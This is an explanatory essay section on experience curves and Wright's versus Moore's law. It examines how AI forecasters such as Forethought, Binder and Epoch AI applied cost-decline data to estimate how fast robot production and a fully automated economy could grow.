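When time was ignored, the labour data gave the classic 20% reduction per doubling of cumulative production. Annual production had a negligible effect once cumulative production and time were accounted for. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the journal version, describes the contributions of experience and other technological progress as roughly similar.

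If the same is true of the technology with m = 0.10 and g = 0.30, half of its yearly decline comes from production and half would happen anyway. Doubling the growth of cumulative production would then make its cost fall at 0.15 a year, midway between the forecasts of Wright's law and Moore's. Nordhaus's combined formula, which did worst in the 2013 test, would then be the best causal description. It can describe the causes well and still forecast badly because ordinary data contain too little information to separate the effects of production and time.

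The wartime shares are rough estimates, though. In the labour data, the part attributed to time alone amounts to an improvement of about 29% a year, which seems too fast for ordinary background progress. Factories were installing a lot of new machinery, which would reduce labour per unit, and they may have done so because of the huge orders. If so, the estimate understates the orders' effect. The researchers also had no product-level data on research spending, so both effects could be overstated.

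The contract-price result is the weakest. When the researchers allowed each branch of the War Department its own trend over time, the effect of cumulative production disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original figure. Many wartime factories were also mass-producing fixed designs, whereas solar panels and computer chips go through many generations, so experience with one design may be less useful for the next. Still, the labour result held up in most of the checks, and it is much better evidence that production lowers costs than another close fit between two smooth curves.

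### Forecasting production

Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, developed a method that could supply the production forecasts that Wright's law needs. They collected the histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that nearly all had spread along an S-curve of similar shape. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, gives the growth rate as

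r = k (1 - (Y/L)^(2/3))

Y is the amount in use, L is the market's saturation level, and k is the initial growth rate. The growth rate is still 86% of its initial value when a technology has reached 5% of its saturation level, but only 37% at the halfway point. This may help explain why Nagy and colleagues saw so much exponential growth, since a record of 10 to 39 years can easily be too short to show the slowdown.

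In hindcasts that began when a technology was at 5% of its final level, the forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual figure, even decades ahead. For solar power in 2050, Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast a median of about 85 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range of 18 to 290. Solar generated 1.9 petawatt-hours worldwide in 2024.

These forecasts imply that the two laws' predictions for solar panel prices will soon diverge. The median forecast is a 45-fold increase in 26 years, or growth of about 0.15 a year, less than half the rate in Lafond and colleagues' historical data. If cumulative production grows in proportion to the energy supplied, Wright's law with w = 0.38 puts the price of panels in 2050 at 24% of its 2024 level, while Moore's law with m = 0.121 puts it at 4%. The production forecast is very uncertain, but the price forecast from Wright's law is much less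 so. Across the 90% range for production, it runs from 15% to 43% of the 2024 level.

The hindcasts may make the method look better than it is. All 120 technologies eventually succeeded, so Nordhaus's objection about missing failures applies here too. The starting point, 5% of a technology's final level, is also known only in hindsight. Wagenvoort estimated that solar power is now between 0.3% and 14% of its final level.

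The diffusion model also leaves out cost and policy. Together with Wright's law, it can forecast costs if solar power spreads much as earlier technologies did. A government deciding whether to buy more panels would still have to estimate separately how much its purchases would add to production.

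## How AI forecasters have used the paper

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) takes some of its numbers from the 2013 paper. It estimates how fast robot production might grow if AI could control robots well enough to do factory work. Robots could then build more robots, and each fall in their cost would speed up production. Such direct use of the paper seems to be rare. Other forecasts of robot production do not use experience curves, and many forecasts of AI itself concern capabilities, which the 2013 test did not cover.

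Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. It published the estimate as a rough note to get feedback and warned that it was less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

### Robots building robots

Forethought expects physical production to grow in three stages. First, people do physical work directed by AI, which might raise output about tenfold. Robots then replace them, and eventually very small machines take over much of the work. Experience curves matter once robots do most of the building.

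With fixed technology, the number of robots would double at regular intervals. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same workforce can make twice as many in a year, so the growth rate doubles. How quickly growth accelerates therefore depends on how many times production must double to halve the cost, which is 1/w in Wright's law.

Forethought estimates the starting speed in two ways. In 2022 US manufacturers added value equal to about half of their physical capital, so they could in principle have reproduced that capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second estimate starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories, and building them quickly, would raise the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labour would bring it back to about one.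 The note is not entirely consistent, since it also gives a figure of "a few years".

### From 62 technologies to robots

Forethought found no reliable experience curve for robots, so it looked at ranges for other industries, which it credits to the supporting file of the 2013 paper. The last column of the table converts these ranges into the more familiar cost reduction per doubling.

| Industry group | Doublings of production to halve the cost | Cost reduction per doubling |
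|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Other | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29% |

The later estimates by Lafond and colleagues mostly agree with these ranges. Their exponents imply 1.2 doublings for transistors, 2.6 for solar panels, 4.2 for beer and 7.7 for magnesium. But Danish wind turbines needed about 14, well outside the energy range, and refined cane sugar, whose cost showed no significant fall, could hardly fit any of the ranges. The ranges probably describe most of the technologies but not the slowest to improve.

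Forethought also used a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which gives 3 doublings for the whole economy, 2 to 10 for agriculture and 0.2 for computer chips. The chip figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.2 for transistors, because Bloom and colleagues measured cumulative research spending, not units made. Applying their figures to robots means assuming that research doubles whenever the number of robots does. The investment firm ARK Invest gives a figure of 1 for robots, but without raw data.

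From all this, Forethought judged that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. The 2013 test did not produce this range, which excludes the slower half of the chemical and energy ranges. The range is still very wide. After the number of robots had doubled ten times, a robot would cost a quarter of its original price at one end and about a thousandth at the other.

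A reasonable argument for borrowing the ranges starts from Nagy and colleagues' postulate that the same kind of process generates every technology's costs, with only the parameters differing. If so, a robot maker with little cost data of its own would do better to start from their collection than from nothing. However, the collection includes only technologies that lasted long enough to leave a record, and general-purpose robots may not last that long.

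### A billion times more robots

Forethought then asked whether robots could reach very short doubling times before running out of energy. It assumed that 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the Earth and that robots could use 5% of it. If a robot needs 100 watts, like a human body, that would power about 10^14 robots. Companies had made fewer than 10^5 humanoid robots, so production could rise by nine orders of magnitude, or about 30 doublings.

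Wright's law is a power law, so if five doublings of production halve the cost, five tenfold increases cut it to a tenth. Forethought assumed that halving the cost takes 5, 3 or 1 doublings, and divided nine tenfold increases in production by each number to find how many times the doubling time would fall tenfold. Starting from one year, the doubling time would fall to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, respectively. At ten doublings per halving, which is still within the chemical and energy ranges, it would fall to about six and a half weeks.

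Forethought suggests the last of its three figures, days or weeks, as a limit based on how fast animals reproduce, not as a forecast of how fast anyone could build a robot. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought uses the experience curves only to argue that robots could reach that limit before using up the available energy.

At the growth rates that Lafond and colleagues measured, cumulative production would rise a billionfold in about 36 years for transistors and about 65 years for solar panels. But a machine that copies itself in days would have little in common with a humanoid robot, so a single curve covering both would be hard to reconcile with the 2013 paper's rule that a unit must keep the same function.

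The starting figure of 100,000 is also debatable because it counts only humanoids. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids, 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, in 2025. Some of what manufacturers learn from making arms must apply to humanoids. If previous experience amounts to ten million robots, only seven orders of magnitude remain, and the middle estimate rises from a few hours to nearly two days.

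A bigger problem is that robots need factories, machine tools and power stations, which industry already has long experience of making. Forethought calls this a major uncertainty in its calculation, since any type of equipment with a slower experience curve could slow the growth of the rest. The world uses energy at a rate of roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, so energy production could grow only about 500-fold before reaching Forethought's limit of 10^16 watts, which is nine doublings instead of 30. If the cost of energy equipment halved with every three doublings, it would fall to about an eighth. If that cost determined the speed of growth, the doubling time would fall from a year to about six and a half weeks, not to a few hours.

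### When production speeds up

The calculation also needs Wright's law to hold while production grows faster and faster, and Nagy and colleagues had almost no data of this kind. A simple model, which is not Forethought's own, gives an idea of what is at stake. Suppose that robots start by doubling once a year, never wear out, and spend all their time making more robots. Their growth rate is inversely proportional to their cost, and it takes three doublings to halve the cost. If N is the number of robots as a multiple of the starting number, and t is time in years, Wright's law gives

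dN/dt = (ln 2) N^(4/3)

which has the solution

N = (1 - t/4.33)^(-3)

In the model, the number of robots becomes infinite after 4.33 years. This is impossible, so the model must fail before then. Under Moore's law with the same initial rate of decline, the cost halves every three years regardless of production, and the robots double about 7.4 times in 4.33 years, a 170-fold increase.

Wright's law with a one-year lag gives a very different result. In the table, this version holds costs at their starting level for the first year.

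| Years | Constant cost | Wright, lagged one year | Moore | Wright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 35 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 96 | 2,300 |

The lagged version never becomes infinite in finite time, though it overtakes Moore's law after about six years. Nagy and colleagues found no significant difference between the lagged and unlagged versions. A year's delay hardly matters for beer or aluminium, but it matters much more for robots, because their production in the unlagged model grows 66-fold in the fourth year alone. That growth would require engineers to learn from those robots and redesign the next ones within months. According to Denain and Rivière, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and more than two years in most Western countries.

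A billionfold increase takes 4.3 years under Wright's law, a little over seven with the lag, nine under Moore's law and 30 at constant cost. The choice of formula changes the date by several years, but all three formulas with falling costs reach it within a decade. Much of this speed comes from the assumption that robots can double every year to begin with.

The model also produces runaway growth if Wright's law explains only part of the decline in robot costs. If production causes half of the initial decline, roughly as in the wartime data, and the other half would happen anyway, the model reaches infinity after six years instead of 4.3. Any effect of production on cost will eventually lead to infinite growth if it is immediate and never weakens, but nobody has measured such an effect at growth rates close to these.

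Later work on forecast errors also suggests caution. Forethought notes that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Suppose a forecaster had ten years of data with growth at that rate, and yearly cost shocks about as large as those for solar panels. If growth continued at the same rate, the error formula from Lafond and colleagues would give a typical error of a factor of 2 for a cost forecast ten years ahead. If robots instead doubled every year, the typical error would be a factor of about 18, larger than the tenfold fall in cost that Wright's law would predict over those ten years. Data from other technologies would help narrow the range, but only if robots behave like them.

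### Learning more from each robot

Readers of Forethought's note disagreed about whether a superintelligent system would follow the same curve as human engineers. One suggested such a system should need fewer doublings to halve the cost, because it could learn faster and would need less hands-on experience.

The counterargument was that learning ten times as much from each robot is equivalent to having made ten times as many. In the formula, this replaces x with 10x:

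y = B (10x)^(-w)

The cost falls at once by a factor of 10^w, or 2.15 if w = 1/3, and then continues to fall with the same exponent as before.

This assumes that the advantage is a fixed multiple, which it might not be. Modern engineers can design a rope bridge that holds on the first attempt, while builders without physics may have needed many failures. Humans might also reach a point where they learn almost nothing from more production, while a more capable system might keep learning. In the discussion, the side defending the one-time gain accepted that a permanently steeper curve was plausible.

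In the simple model, the disagreement makes little difference to the timing. A one-time tenfold gain in learning brings the runaway forward from 4.3 years to 2.0, and a permanently steeper curve, with 1.5 doublings per halving instead of three, brings it forward to 2.2. Whether there is a plateau seems to matter more, because if costs stopped falling, the robots would double at a constant rate.

### Forecasts without an experience curve

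Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoided the problem by assuming that technology would not improve. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on each industry's equipment and buildings. From these he calculated the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could reproduce itself. Its output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years including construction delays.

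This is better support for Forethought's starting speed than the price of one humanoid robot, because it includes the steel, electricity and machinery that the robots would need. It also casts doubt on using a robot experience curve for the acceleration. Binder found that robots and computer chips make up such a small part of total output that even a tenfold increase in their cost would barely slow growth. By the same reasoning, making them ten times cheaper would barely speed growth up. Growth depends most on the costs of ordinary industrial goods.

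Binder's maximum rate assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. If it reinvested half, it would double every 20 months. The transition from today's economy would also be slower, and electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time. Binder expects new technology to raise the growth rate after a few doublings, but the estimate of yearly doubling does not depend on that expectation or on whether Wright's law or Moore's law is correct.

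Denain and Rivière looked at an earlier period, before robots do much of the work of building robots. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, but they consider this trend unreliable because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing. They instead examined past surges in demand. In the Second World War, for example, annual growth in US fighter aircraft production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold.

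If demand for capable robots surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could plausibly be producing 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, provided that suppliers of precision gears expanded aggressively. Such a surge would provide the evidence needed to choose between Wright's law and Moore's law, which the 2013 data lacked.

In the later podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought's Tom Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for the economy eventually doubling every week. Going from yearly to weekly doubling requires large improvements in technology, so they cannot rely on Binder's calculation alone.

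### From costs to capabilities

It is more tempting to use the 2013 result as a reason to trust trend lines for AI itself. This works best for costs. According to Forethought, the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years. An arithmetic operation of a given precision doesn't change from year to year, so its cost is close to what Nagy and colleagues studied. At that doubling rate, a forecast that was wrong by a factor of 1.5 after ten years, the typical error in the 2013 test, would be about 14 months early or late. The error could well be larger, since technologies with fast-falling costs tend to be harder to forecast.

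Benchmark scores have a maximum, unlike the costs studied in the paper. A score that rises from 40% to 80% cannot double again, so scores cannot grow exponentially for long. A forecaster could use the error rate instead, but the last few questions may be much harder than the first or have wrong answers in the answer key.

The length of the tasks an AI can complete has no upper limit, so it can grow exponentially. But an eight-hour programming task is not the same as eight one-hour tasks, because it may require planning and recovery from earlier mistakes. An hour of task length therefore measures something different as the AI improves, so the typical forecast errors that the 2013 paper found don't carry over.

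There is still a case for extrapolating. Nagy and colleagues were surprised to find common trends with a measure as crude as unit cost. Their results make it less likely that steady improvement is unique to computing, and a forecaster with no specific reason to expect a change may do best by extending the trend. But this is an argument by analogy, and anyone who relies on it should run hindcasts on capability data to measure the errors.

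Even with a reliable capability trend, forecasters would still not know what a given level of capability means in practice. Binder points out that the cost of a fixed level of AI capability falls rapidly each year. Such a trend can help predict when something AI already does will become cheap, but not when AI will first be able to do a plumber's job, because there is no earlier price to extrapolate from. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AI that can do human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Like Forethought, and like Denain and Rivière, he assumes AI has the necessary abilities and estimates how fast production could then grow.
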